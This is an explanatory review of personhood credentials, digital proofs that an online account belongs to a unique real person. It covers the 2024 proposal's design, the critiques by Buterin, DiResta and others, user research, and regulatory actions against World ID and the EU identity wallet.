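# Personhood credentials: the criticism, the authors' answers and the policy debate

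## What did Jain and his coauthors propose?

In an August 2024 paper, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and 29 coauthors proposed personhood credentials (PHCs) as a response to AI systems that pass for people online. A PHC is a digital credential certifying that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. The issuer, which could be a government, company or community, checks each person before giving out the credential. The holder can then show a website or app (the "service provider") that a real person is behind an account, without giving a name.

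The idea builds on decades of work by cryptographers on anonymous credentials, which let a person prove one fact, such as being over 18, and nothing else. Blockchain communities developed proof of personhood, a family of schemes for showing that each account belongs to a different real person, to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many people. Jain and his coauthors wanted a broader term because many of those schemes aim to give each person in the world a single identity, sometimes using body scans, and exist to hand out a cryptocurrency or votes. Their definition requires neither worldwide reach nor biometrics. Hitzig, an economist then at OpenAI, said in an episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2024) about the paper that she and Jain wanted to bring the cryptographers' work into policy debates about AI, where they thought it got too little attention.

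### The problem as the authors saw it

Jain, a product manager at Microsoft, explained the reasoning in the same episode. People have long tolerated some deception online in exchange for anonymity and open access to information. AI makes that deception worse, because convincing fake content keeps getting cheaper and easier to make. He expected more persuasive scams, and more trouble for people trying to recover an account or repair a damaged reputation. He also saw more serious dangers to children and to democratic debate.

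Jain and his coauthors trace the problem to two trends. AI-run accounts are becoming hard to tell from people by their writing, their faces and voices, and their actions on a site, from browsing to carrying out a plan. They are also becoming cheap to run in bulk, because a given level of ability costs less over time and anyone can download capable models. Volume alone can do damage. In 2017, bots using far cruder tools flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with nearly 18 million comments on net neutrality.

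Existing defences either fail or require too much of users. Bot operators could already pay workers a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, and AI can now solve them directly. One person can acquire many phone numbers and email addresses, and sites can use them to track that person around the web. A selfie with a driving licence reveals the holder's legal identity, and image generators can forge such photos. Subscription fees keep out poorer users and do little to stop profitable fraud. Watermarks and AI-text detectors miss networks of fake accounts that push an agenda by reposting things real people wrote.

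Later evidence mostly supports Jain and his coauthors. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), which proposes a part of the web open only to clients that a person vouches for, collects measurements from several studies. One program passes every challenge of a widely used CAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. In a test where judges talked to a human and a machine side by side, they mistook a model with a humanlike persona for the human 73% of the time. Porcelli also reports that automated traffic exceeded 53% of all web traffic in 2025, but this is weaker evidence because the figure includes harmless programs such as search crawlers as well as deceptive ones.

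### Two requirements

Jain and his coauthors set two requirements for any personhood credential system. The first is a credential limit, which means each issuer gives at most one credential to each person. The issuer therefore needs an effective check for duplicates when people enrol. It also needs expiry dates or repeated authentication, so that a thief or buyer cannot use someone else's credential indefinitely.

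The other is unlinkable pseudonymity. A user has a separate pseudonym at each service, and services and issuers cannot link these pseudonyms even if they cooperate. To achieve this, the issuer keeps as little identifying information as it can and learns nothing when the holder uses the credential. The service provider learns only that the user holds a valid credential and, if the user agrees, that they have not yet used it on that service. The guarantee covers only the credential, so a site that recognises people by their browser settings can still do so.

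Enrolment happens once per issuer. The applicant presents a root of trust, the evidence behind the credential, which can be a state document, a body scan, or the word of people the issuer already trusts. The issuer compares this with what earlier applicants presented. If it finds no match, the applicant's phone generates a secret, and the issuer adds a public value computed from it to its list of valid credentials. An issuer that relies on passports can record which passport numbers have been used without recording which credential went to which number. It still has to be careful, because the time of issue might reveal the link.

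The authors acknowledge weaknesses in each root of trust. About 850 million people have no official identity document. Body scans depend on hardware that is hard for outsiders to inspect. Vouching is good evidence that a person exists, but it does little to show that they have enrolled only once, because two separate circles of friends may each vouch for them.

Using the credential takes a few seconds of computation and doesn't require going back to the issuer. When a site asks for the credential, typically at sign-up, the phone computes the user's pseudonym for that site and sends it with a proof that the user holds a valid credential from which the pseudonym was derived. The site checks the proof and opens an account only if the pseudonym doesn't already have one.

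### A worked example

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain who had no part in the 2024 paper, gives a compact notation for this kind of system in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025). The 2024 paper sketches a similar mechanism using pairs of public and private keys.

Let H be a hash function. This is a public recipe that turns any input into a string of fixed length, always gives the same string for the same input, and cannot feasibly be run backwards. Ana's phone holds a secret s, a long random number. A public registry of valid credentials holds H(s). When Ana joins a forum, her phone computes H(s, forum) and sends that string as her user ID. With it goes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is:

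*I know a number s such that H(s) is in the registry and H(s, forum) is the ID I have just sent.*

The forum can check the proof to confirm that the new ID belongs to some entry in the registry, but it cannot find out which one.

Suppose the forum bans Ana and puts H(s, forum) on a blocklist. If she tries to register again, her phone produces the same string, since neither her secret nor the forum's name has changed. To get a different string, she would need a second secret t with H(t) in the registry, but the issuer will not add H(t) because it has already enrolled her. If she makes up a t herself, the proof fails because H(t) is not in the registry.

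Suppose Ana also uses a marketplace, where her ID is H(s, market), and the two companies compare their lists of users. They see two strings with no visible relation, and only someone who knows s can tell that both belong to her. If she had given both companies her phone number, they could have matched her accounts immediately. If the issuer also shares its data, it can contribute H(s) and perhaps Ana's name, but not s. The secret must be random, because if s were a passport number, the companies could hash every possible passport number until they found a match.

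The forum can also allow more than one account per person. Hitzig gave Microsoft Research the example of a social media platform that permits five. One way to do this is to add a counter to the hash. Ana then has H(s, forum, 1) through H(s, forum, 5), and the forum cannot tell that they belong to the same person. If the forum bans one, she still has the other four.

A ban also lasts only as long as the user keeps the same secret. If Ana loses her phone and the issuer enrols her again with a new secret, she appears to the forum as a new user. Her old entry also stays valid unless the issuer knows which one to cancel, and the privacy requirement discourages the issuer from keeping a record that links her to it. The 2024 authors concede that easy replacement weakens the credential limit. They suggest partial remedies, including back-up codes, encrypted records and short validity periods, but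 short validity periods cause the same problem if every renewal comes with a new secret.

### Why several issuers

The credential limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person can hold credentials from several issuers. The authors chose this design over two extremes and call the result "bounded" credentials.

An issuer that gave out unlimited credentials would not need to check for duplicates, so it could do without identifying records. It would also have little power over anyone. But sites could not limit anything per person, and a banned user could get another credential. If a single issuer gave each person one credential, sites could enforce the strictest possible limit. But people who distrusted that issuer, or objected to its way of checking them, would have to accept it anyway or go without a credential. Losing a credential would matter more because there would be no other issuer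 to turn to, and the issuer would have more reason to keep records that identify its holders.

Jain and his coauthors propose having several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. If a site accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, nobody can have more than three accounts. The authors concede that a limit of three accounts per person is worse for stopping deception than a limit of one, but they consider three a much smaller problem than a hundred. They also argue that limited supply makes credentials more expensive to buy, and that a person with only one gives up more by selling it.

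The authors don't say how many issuers would be too many, though their compromise depends on that number, since each issuer a site accepts can let one person open more accounts. They suggest that sites combine issuers whose conditions few people can meet at once, such as residence in different states. Issuers that rely on the same identity card might also check privately with one another whether a card has already been used to get a credential. That would restore a stricter limit, but some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another. The authors say these problems have no perfect solution and ask for more research.

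### What the credentials are for

The paper describes three uses for personhood credentials. The first is countering sockpuppets, which are accounts in the name of people who do not exist. A site can cap the number of verified accounts per person, then label them, boost them or let users filter out the rest. The second is countering bot attacks. A site can stop suspended users from returning under new accounts, and it can give out free trials or concert tickets once per person. The third is delegation, which means authorising an AI agent to act on a person's behalf. An assistant that negotiates a sale could prove that it represents a real person, who would lose the ability to vouch for assistants on the site if this one caused harm and they did nothing about it.

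The credential makes it harder to run dating scams or post AI-written falsehoods from a thousand accounts, but a fraudster can still do either from one verified account. The credential also does not show who someone is, so it cannot by itself expose a person who uses another's face. Hitzig told Microsoft Research that the credentials let people escape the trade-off between anonymity and accountability. That is true of accountability to a site, which can shut out a pseudonymous user, but not of accountability in court. The authors note that somebody harmed by an AI agent would have to identify its owner to sue, and a personhood credential alone does not make that possible.

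All three uses assume that there are some things AI cannot do. Tobin South, a coauthor from the MIT Media Lab, said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", the American office that issues driving licences, and that even the most sophisticated AI cannot fake or break cryptography. The in-person visit may have happened in the past, as with a passport, which is good evidence because its holder had to complete steps in person to get it. These assumed limits protect enrolment and the proof, but they don't stop holders from later letting a program or a paying stranger use the account.

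### Risks, recommendations and interests

A chapter of the paper describes four risks. The first is to equitable access, because people who lack documents or have little skill with technology could lose access to services that require a credential. The second is to free expression. People may speak less freely if they fear that a site can trace them, even when it cannot, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Third, issuers and large service providers may accumulate power. Fourth, the system may fail through attack or error, for example if an issuer forges credentials, a site tricks users into uploading their identity documents, or someone loses a phone.

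The authors make two groups of recommendations to governments, technologists and standards bodies. The first is to adapt existing systems by re-examining the standards for checking identity remotely, measuring how common deceptive accounts are on large platforms, and setting norms for AI agents. The second is to give priority to personhood credentials by paying for development and pilots, perhaps building on driving licences and passports, and by encouraging sites to accept the credentials where they now ask for identity documents but don't need a legal name. The authors suggest public comment procedures as one starting point. They leave open whether some uses should give people a right to several verified pseudonyms.

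Jain and his coauthors reported no trial of a credential in their 2024 paper. Jain told Microsoft Research that much empirical work remained, including studying how people react to the credentials and whether they make anyone more confident online. More than two years later, Porcelli still describes the proposal as a concept and framework that has not been deployed. Systems with similar aims exist, including World ID, which scans irises, but Jain and his coauthors did not assess whether any meets their two requirements.

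They did not endorse one either. They say they disagree about which roots of trust to use, including government documents, biometrics and vouching, and about whether a system should enrol people worldwide or within one region. The paper does not give the full view of any coauthor or employer, which matters when reading the individual statements by Jain, Hitzig and South above.

The coauthors came from companies, universities and civil society. MIT Media Lab's *How “personhood credentials” could help prove you’re a human online* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT and Harvard among their institutions. Some contributors had a stake in the outcome. The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) took part, as did its members Microsoft and SpruceID. DIF, which works on decentralised identity standards, then recommended them as ideally suited to a system with many issuers.

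OpenAI has the best-known interest in the proposal. Several authors worked there, and its products add to the problem. Its co-founder and chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led the initial development of World ID, one possible remedy. The authors disclose Altman's two roles in a footnote and thank a Tools for Humanity employee for contributing to their ideas. The paper does not favour World ID. Its proposal does not require biometrics, and the authors argue against a single issuer for everybody and state that they do not endorse World ID.

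## Would the credentials protect anonymity and free speech?

Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, objected to the whole approach. He told The Washington Post that many such schemes assume "society and individuals will have to change their behaviors" because companies have put chatbots into everything. He would rather the companies released safer products. Futurism's *CAPTCHAs Becoming Useless as AI Gets Smarter, Scientists Warn*, which quotes these remarks, agrees with him. It suggests that AI companies watermark their models' output or build better detectors, though it admits that neither is foolproof.

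Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) had already given a partial answer in *Personhood credentials*, which Jain co-wrote. They argue that institutions under pressure from AI-run accounts will act against them, and that without a private option they may turn to identity checks that tie a person's legal name to a record of everything they do online. They cite, for example, a plan by two Chinese government bodies for a national system linking online activity to legal identities. A credential that reveals no name is clearly better than such a system.

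But Gilliard asked who should carry the burden, and the paper barely addresses that. Holders would have to enrol, guard their credentials and renew them, while the paper does not recommend that AI developers pay. Gilliard's own remedy, safer products, is also incomplete because it would not withdraw the models that anyone can already download and run.

Identity checks have spread since 2024, mostly through laws meant to protect children rather than stop bots. About half of US states have an age-verification law for websites, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group.

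The credentials' effect on anonymity would depend on what they replace. If a site that now asks for a photo of a passport switched to a credential, it would learn less about its users. But a site that now asks for nothing might add a credential because it is cheap and sounds harmless, and its users would then face a new check.

### Buterin's case against one identity per person

Buterin's June 2025 post, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, examines the design in more detail, though he did not write it as a reply to the 2024 paper. He criticizes any digital ID that gives each person exactly one identity and uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide whose it is, such as World ID or a scheme built on passports. He thinks the proofs are a real gain, because sites that only need to know that a visitor is over 18 often get the visitor's whole legal identity today, but his objections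 hold even if the cryptography works perfectly.

He expects social media companies to limit each user to one ID because that suits their business, even though an app could let each person have many unlinked IDs. Today an average person can easily open about five Google accounts, and many people keep one social media account under their own name and another that their colleagues don't know about. With one ID per user, they would lose the second account and could end up with less anonymity in practice than they have now.

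His next concern is coercion. Ana's IDs in the earlier example, H(s, forum) and H(s, market), look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know her secret s. An official who forces her to hand over s can compute her ID for any service and search for it in that service's records. Buterin notes that the US government has started requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Employers could also make disclosure a condition of a job. If Ana had opened her accounts with two unrelated email addresses, she could have disclosed one account and hidden the other.

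Buterin describes a partial defence in which the user and the app's operator compute each ID together, so Ana could not prove which account was hers without the operator's help. This makes coercion harder, but an official who can compel Ana may be able to compel the operator too.

Giving everyone five identities would not solve the problem, because an official who knows that everyone has five can demand all five. Buterin also thinks people need spare identities, since pseudonyms are easy to expose. Just 33 bits of information are enough to pick out one person on Earth (2³³ is about 8.6 billion), and AI tools can gather that much from someone's word choice, posting times and favourite topics. He has published anonymously by writing in other languages and using a model on his own computer to translate the text into English.

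### N identities at a cost of N squared

Buterin still wants some limit. He considers dropping identity checks and charging a flat price per account, as the Something Awful forum did with a $10 fee that users lost if the forum banned them. He rejects this as a general solution because some services need to reach people who can't pay and a flat price gives large players too much influence.

Buterin supposes that A has ten times the resources of B. A can buy ten times as many votes, or accounts that act as votes by liking and reposting. Each vote is also worth ten times as much to A, who has ten times as much at stake in the result. A therefore gains 100 times as much as B from voting. Buterin concludes that if N identities are worth N² to the person who holds them, they should cost N².

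The table compares the two ways of charging, with the first identity priced at one unit. Under Buterin's rule, the Nth identity costs N² − (N − 1)², or 2N − 1, units.

| Identities held | Total cost at a flat price | Total cost under Buterin's rule | Cost of the last one under his rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 199 |

Someone who wants one public account and one private one needs four units, while someone who wants 100 fake supporters needs 10,000. The units could be effort instead of money. The rule also sets no maximum, so an official can't know how many identities to demand.

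Buterin concedes that this ideal is hard to achieve. One obstacle is that whoever sets the price must know how many identities the buyer already has. Otherwise, a person who wants 100 can pose as 100 first-time buyers and pay only 100 units.

A personhood credential could supply that count within a single site. If the proof disclosed the counter in H(s, forum, 5), the forum would know that this was somebody's fifth account and could charge nine units for it, without learning whose it was. People could then have second accounts again, but they would not be protected from coercion, because anyone who obtained s could still compute the whole series.

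Buterin's practical answer is "pluralistic identity", in which no single issuer dominates. Communities can build it by having members vouch for one another, as the Circles project does. It also already exists without being planned, since most sites accept several kinds of login or ID. People hold different combinations of these, and each extra one takes more effort to get than the last. Buterin estimates that the effort of getting N of them grows faster than N².

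### How far the argument applies to bounded credentials

Adler and colleagues also reject a system with one issuer and one credential per person. Like Buterin, they would let people hold more than one identity, and they worry about an issuer that nobody can avoid. Buterin sees the danger when one form of ID nears 100% of the market, because sites can then refuse all others. World ID is far from that share worldwide. Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million verified people. A national ID card could reach that share much sooner within one country.

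The 2024 paper calls for a limit on credentials per person that is low enough for sites to control abuse, while Buterin wants no limit that an outsider can easily name. If a forum accepts three issuers and everyone can enrol with all three, an official can demand all three credentials. But if people hold anywhere from one to three, someone who hands over one can plausibly claim to have no more.

The authors' ideas for tightening the limit, through the choice of issuers or checks between them, would weaken that defence. Either measure would leave most people with only one credential that the site accepts. If the site allows one account per credential, they would be in the position Buterin describes.

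The paper did anticipate the loss of second accounts. Sites could allow each holder several unlinked accounts, and the authors left open whether people should sometimes have a right to them. Buterin's prediction about business incentives is a good reason to grant that right, since companies may well allow only one account if the choice is theirs.

The paper offers less protection against coercion. Its privacy requirement covers issuers and services that cooperate with each other, and a footnote extends it to governments that force services to hand over their records. Neither protects a holder whom the government forces to reveal the secret. A phone could replace the secret at every renewal and delete the old one, so a forced disclosure would expose only recent accounts. But a banned user could then come back after each renewal.

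### Can the credentials stay voluntary?

People who distrust the credentials would have less to fear if they could decline them. Adler and colleagues say the credentials are less likely to exclude people economically if sites require them only for extra features, not for the basic service. But other parts of the paper suggest that people who decline could be worse off.

They predict that AI agents without a credential will look suspect, citing a result in economics known as unraveling. When sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the best ones do so, and buyers conclude that the rest are below average. The best of the remaining sellers then have a reason to prove their quality too, and the process continues until only the worst offer no proof. Similarly, agents with trustworthy owners would show a credential, and people would distrust the others.

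The result depends on proof being easy to get and available to everyone. A person may have no credential because they have no passport or fear being traced. Strangers can't tell these reasons from a bad one, so they would suspect honest people too.

The authors concede that others may discount what people write, or even label it disinformation, if those people choose not to verify themselves. The credentials could also help some speakers, because readers may believe a claim they would otherwise have dismissed as the work of a bot. A dissident might benefit, unless the government kept dissidents from getting credentials, for instance by blocking the hardware that an issuer needs.

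The paper quotes *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, in which the US Supreme Court called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". The constitutional protection in that case restrains American governments, so it would do little against a private site that hides unverified posts, or against readers who ignore them.

Two of the paper's suggestions could add to the pressure. The authors propose that governments promote the credentials in public comment processes, where people respond to planned regulations. They also say governments might define situations in which people have a right to interact only with other real people. If one user of a site had that right, all the others would have to prove they were real.

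### How identity systems spread

Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher and coauthor of the 2024 paper, writes in her 2026 essay *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that the case for the credentials is real. But she warns that they could turn into "a system of invasive checkpointing". Platforms want fewer bots, banks want less fraud and governments want compliance. Each demand may seem reasonable, but together they could make a credential a requirement for ordinary life online.

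Her main precedent is the US Social Security number. The government launched it in 1936 to keep records for Social Security payments, and by her account the card carried a notice that it was not to be used for identification. In 1943 an executive order required federal agencies to use the number in any new system that had to identify people. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, and a 1970 law required banks to collect it. Private companies started using it because it was convenient and nearly everyone had one. DiResta also mentions India's Aadhaar, which began as a unique number and became a biometric ID central to benefits, banking and insurance.

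Social Security numbers are only partly comparable to personhood credentials. A Social Security number is useful to agencies and companies because it lets them match records about the same person, which unlinkable pseudonyms would prevent. But more and more services could still demand a credential, even if this added nothing to any file on the holder.

Experience with national systems suggests that this can happen even if a credential isn't compulsory for everyone. In *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials*, Larkin and DiResta (2026) cite their earlier study of seven countries' digital IDs, which found that people often signed up because they needed the ID for essential services.

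Law can slow the spread of credential requirements. India's Supreme Court ruled that banks may not insist on Aadhaar details from people opening an account. Adler and colleagues cite that ruling when they ask whether sites that cannot now require government ID should also be barred from requiring a government-issued personhood credential, but they do not answer. DiResta argues that much of the internet should stay open to people who have verified nothing. She would keep strict checks for fields such as banking, law and health, and she wants people to have several ways to prove they are real.

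Neither EFF nor the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) appears to have published a position on personhood credentials. According to DiResta, the ACLU praised Utah's new digital identity law, which is designed to let people control each disclosure. But that law covers state ID, which can reveal the holder's identity.

EFF's recent criticism is about age checks. Barnett writes that most age-verification laws tend to fail at keeping children out and threaten everyone's privacy, and she rejects zero-knowledge proofs as a solution. Part of her criticism also applies to personhood credentials, because a proof can hide a user's name but doesn't help someone who has no credential or doesn't want to show one.

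### What users say

In *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 potential users, nearly all in the United States and Europe, for about an hour and a half each in October 2024. The participants watched a short video explaining the credentials and discussed six possible uses, including banking, healthcare and social media. They then sketched their own designs and filled in a brief survey.

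Many participants were wary because they couldn't judge the risks of an unfamiliar system. One had heard of World ID's iris scans and preferred to keep using email because she knew what information she was giving away with it. Others worried about the power of the issuers. Some saw benefits. One was a gamer tired of playing against bots, and another was a woman who suspected bots were taking places in the paid online studies she relied on for income.

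Participants trusted governments most as issuers overall, but they were divided over social media. One said she did not want a government credential there because it would add "another layer of surveillance". Adler and colleagues had predicted this fear of being watched, and she expressed it after watching the video.

The study shows how people reason, but not how common each view is. Of the 23 participants, 87% had a bachelor's degree and 65% had a background in technology, so they probably understood the idea better than most people would. The uses they discussed also mixed personhood credentials with ordinary identity checks, such as background checks, where an employer needs to know who the applicant is. Some participants wanted features that would undermine the privacy design, such as repeated face or fingerprint scans, and one wanted issuers to keep synchronised copies of everyone's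 information.

DiResta found a larger gap between uses in a November 2025 survey conducted with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research group. Over 75% of respondents were willing to use credentials in finance or medicine, but only about 25% on social media. DiResta said the survey would be released soon, but no full report appears to have come out. Until one does, outsiders can't check the sample or the question wording.

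If the figures hold up, they are a problem for the 2024 proposal. Banks and hospitals usually need to know who their customers and patients are, so a credential that hides the holder's name is less useful to them. People seem least willing to use one on social media, where the authors hoped to limit fake accounts.

People may accept a compulsory check for one purpose but refuse it for general use. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, a 2026 review of research on age checks, reports that 78% of Australian adults in a 2021 survey supported a government-mandated system to keep under-18s away from online pornography. The surveys it covers also found that people worried about privacy and civil liberties.

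Low uptake would also make it harder to keep the credentials voluntary on social media. If only a quarter of users had one, honest people could decline to get one without arousing suspicion, but bots could also operate without one unnoticed. To keep the bots out, a platform would have to require the credential even from people who had chosen not to get one.

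## Who would be left out, and who would control the issuers?

A platform that required a credential from everyone would also shut out people who want one but can't get it. Who those people are depends mostly on the root of trust. DiResta distinguishes four: state documents, the body, other people's vouching, and devices. Each gives somebody the power to turn applicants away or cut them off later.

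| Root of trust | Example | Who cannot enrol | Who can refuse or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| State documents | EU Digital Identity Wallet | People without the right papers or a suitable phone | The state that issues the identity |
| Body scans | World ID | People whose irises can't be scanned, or who live far from a scanner | The operator, and governments that ban its scanners |
| Vouching | BrightID, which analyses a network of social connections | Newcomers, isolated people and others with few connections | Other members, and whoever sets the rules for counting connections |
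| Devices | Apple's tokens for skipping CAPTCHAs | People without an approved device | The manufacturer |

Devices are the weakest of the four as evidence of a person. A device check shows only that a request comes from genuine hardware, so someone with three phones can pass it three times.

### People who cannot enrol

In 2024, Adler and colleagues put the number of people without an official digital identity for online transactions at 3.3 billion. That figure presumably includes nearly all of the 850 million people without an official identity document, which leaves almost 2.5 billion who have a document but can't use it online. They could gain most from a credential built on existing identity documents.

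Access would depend heavily on which identity document a person has. Some passports and identity cards contain a chip with signed data, so an issuer can check them remotely. People with other documents often have to send a photo, which AI can forge, or turn up in person.

Enrolment doesn't guarantee that a system will recognise someone later. India's Aadhaar has registered over a billion people using their irises and fingerprints. DiResta writes that authentication failures have reportedly kept eligible people from food rations and welfare benefits. Manual labour wears down fingerprints, so the people who most need the benefits may be among the most likely to fail the check. A personhood credential that relied on repeated body scans to stop theft could have the same problem.

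Checking for duplicates creates another difficulty, which Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, describes in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020). Suppose an iris scanner wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. That error rate is low enough for unlocking a phone, which compares the user with one stored record. But a new applicant to a system with a billion members would be compared with all of them, and would wrongly match about 10,000.

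Aadhaar therefore combines two irises with ten fingerprints. If errors in the two irises were independent, both would falsely match once in 10 billion comparisons, or about 0.1 false matches per applicant. The operator still has to decide how many matching measurements count as a duplicate. Too low a threshold will reject honest newcomers, but Ford warns that too high a threshold could let a fraudster enrol again with a few real measurements and some invented ones.

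Adler and colleagues' main answer to exclusion is to have several issuers, so that someone who can't meet one issuer's requirements can try another. They suggest that sites choose issuers with their own users in mind. A site whose users mostly live in one state might accept a credential based on that state's ID and another that is common among its other users. Issuers should also have fallback procedures, tested on unusual cases, for people who lose a credential or change citizenship. They add that a web with credentials should also be compared with a possible future web where AI accounts are impossible to spot. People there may start to distrust all strangers online, which could also hurt some groups more than others.

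Having several issuers reduces exclusion only if they accept different kinds of evidence. A refugee without a passport gains nothing from ten issuers that all require one, and DiResta notes that many private systems start from a government document. The 2024 paper calls for authorities to make sure that every group can reach vital services, but it does not specify which issuers a site would have to accept.

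### Ford's in-person alternative

Ford had argued four years earlier that personhood should not rest on identity documents at all. He was writing about online democracy, where he thinks nationality, birthplace and other recorded attributes should not affect who gets a vote. He also considers documents poor evidence, because one deceived or bribed clerk can be enough to start a false identity, and a person's papers can't show that they have no second set. Stricter checks would intrude further on privacy. Document requirements already exclude refugees, undocumented migrants and stateless people "whose only crime may have been to be unlucky".

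His alternative is the "pseudonym party", which relies on people being in only one place at a time. People gather in an enclosed area before a deadline, when the organisers close the entrances. They then leave one at a time, each showing a code that an organiser scans. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone present can check that it has no more codes than there were people. Nobody shows ID, and people can wear masks.

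Events in different towns must close their doors at the same moment, or one person could attend two. Organisers might also invent an event and back it up with fake video. To catch them, Ford would hold a secret lottery among volunteers and send the winners to other towns as witnesses.

This enforces a limit of one per person without storing documents or body scans. But people have to turn up by a deadline, and noon in one part of the world is 3 a.m. in another. Prisoners, people with limited mobility and anyone working a shift may also miss it. Because the codes expire, those who miss an event may have to wait months for the next one. Ford suggests varying the times and letting people at work prove where they were through location tracking, though this would reduce their privacy. Fresh codes would also let a banned user return after each event.

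Ford concludes that only pseudonym parties plausibly meet all of the four goals he set: inclusion, equality, security and privacy. He calls his comparison with other methods informal. Adler and colleagues mention the parties only briefly, as one way to choose the first trusted members of a vouching network.

### World ID, a private issuer

World ID relies on biometrics instead. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and face. Software converts the iris images into a code and compares it with the codes of earlier applicants. If there is no match, the person receives a World ID, which they can use to send websites a zero-knowledge proof with a different identifier for each context.

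World attracted early users partly by giving out its own cryptocurrency, including in developing countries. DiResta reports concerns about whether those users understood the risks. Adler and colleagues warn that tokens can complicate the financial relationship between an issuer and its holders.

World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Two years later it counted over 18 million verified people and 475 million uses of the proofs, about 26 per person, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). The foundation that oversees World had just raised $52.5 million by selling tokens to investors, and it plans to support the system with fees from apps.

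In October 2026 the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck adopted World ID, as did the video-call service Zoom, according to Nusca (2026) in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*. The investment firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees, who may find it hard to refuse. Zoom's badge goes beyond personhood, because it indicates that a participant is who they claim to be as well as human. World also launched tools for banks that combine its credentials with checks that a live person is present, as Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

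World ID aims to meet both of the 2024 paper's requirements by comparing irises to enforce the credential limit and using separate identifiers to keep a user's accounts unlinkable. Critics see the main weakness at enrolment, where World has to keep data derived from each iris to recognise people who come back. World has published the Orb's hardware designs, but Adler and colleagues caution that this does not fully settle whether a scanner is sound.

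### What European regulators decided

BayLDA, Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, handled the main European case because World's only establishment in the European Economic Area was in Bavaria. It announced its decision in *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024).

In the full decision, BayLDA (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation, as World's foundation was then called, for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It ordered the foundation to erase data collected through its European operation, obtain explicit consent for storing and comparing iris data, and let users have theirs erased. The foundation would have to stop the comparisons in that operation until it met the last two demands. Ignoring any of the main orders would carry a €50,000 penalty. But the deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, and World told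 the authority that it would appeal. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been published.

The foundation replied that the codes were not personal data, because it did not link them to names or World IDs and used them to establish that someone was a unique person, not which person. It also said it had voluntarily deleted the codes in May 2024 and switched to a system that splits each code into pieces and compares them without reassembling them. BayLDA's orders cover the pieces as well. The foundation's own subsidiary helped run the new system, so keeping the pieces separate depended partly on contracts between closely connected organisations. The foundation pointed to these contracts, which penalised the subsidiary and Tools for Humanity for merging the pieces.

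Damien Kieran, World's privacy chief, told Euronews (2024) that the ruling concerned a period when World kept iris codes in a database, which it no longer did. He called for a clear legal definition of anonymisation.

The foundation's other argument, that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose of the World-ID system", raises a problem for personhood credentials in general. Suppose Ana has her iris data erased and later returns to an Orb. The system has nothing to compare her with, so it enrols her as a new person. If World cancelled her old credential when it erased her data, she never holds two at once. But, as with a lost phone, her new pseudonyms let her escape old bans.

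Adler and colleagues suggest a right to be forgotten as a check on issuers, so their proposal contains the same conflict. An issuer could require a waiting period before re-enrolment, but it would have to keep the data until then.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, had earlier ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting data for up to three months, a measure announced in *The Agency orders a precautionary measure which prevents Worldcoin from continuing* (2024). People had complained that the company scanned minors, gave too little information and prevented users from withdrawing consent. Spain's National Court upheld the order, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). The company then made a binding commitment not to operate in Spain until Bavaria reached a final decision, as the agency reported in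 *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024).

In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, that it would reopen in Barcelona the next month. It would offer benefits such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens, and a new design would anonymise data once it left the Orb. The agency formally warned that the plans might break data protection law, but did not find that they did (AEPD, 2026). It said that a code used to check whether someone has registered before appears to be biometric data. It doubted that users fully control data they can reach only through the company's app. It also found that the company's documents did not settle whether the scans were necessary and proportionate, a test that includes considering an alternative without biometrics. The company postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch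 postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

### The EU wallet, a state issuer

EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds "person identification data" (PID), a record that must be unique to one person within that state. According to Porcelli, websites and companies that query the wallet must register under rules that apply from 24 December. The European Commission has also urged member states to offer a separate age-verification system by the end of the year, which can show that someone is old enough to enter a site but not that they have only one account there.

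Porcelli's Clear Human Web would turn the wallet into a source of anonymous proofs. If sites queried the wallet directly, each would have to register, and they could recognise the same person by comparing what they received. Porcelli therefore puts an issuer between the wallet and the sites. The wallet shows the issuer that its owner has a valid PID, without revealing a name. The issuer then signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them (a blind signature). The owner's browser uses up one token for each session on a site, and the site checks the signature without contacting the issuer.

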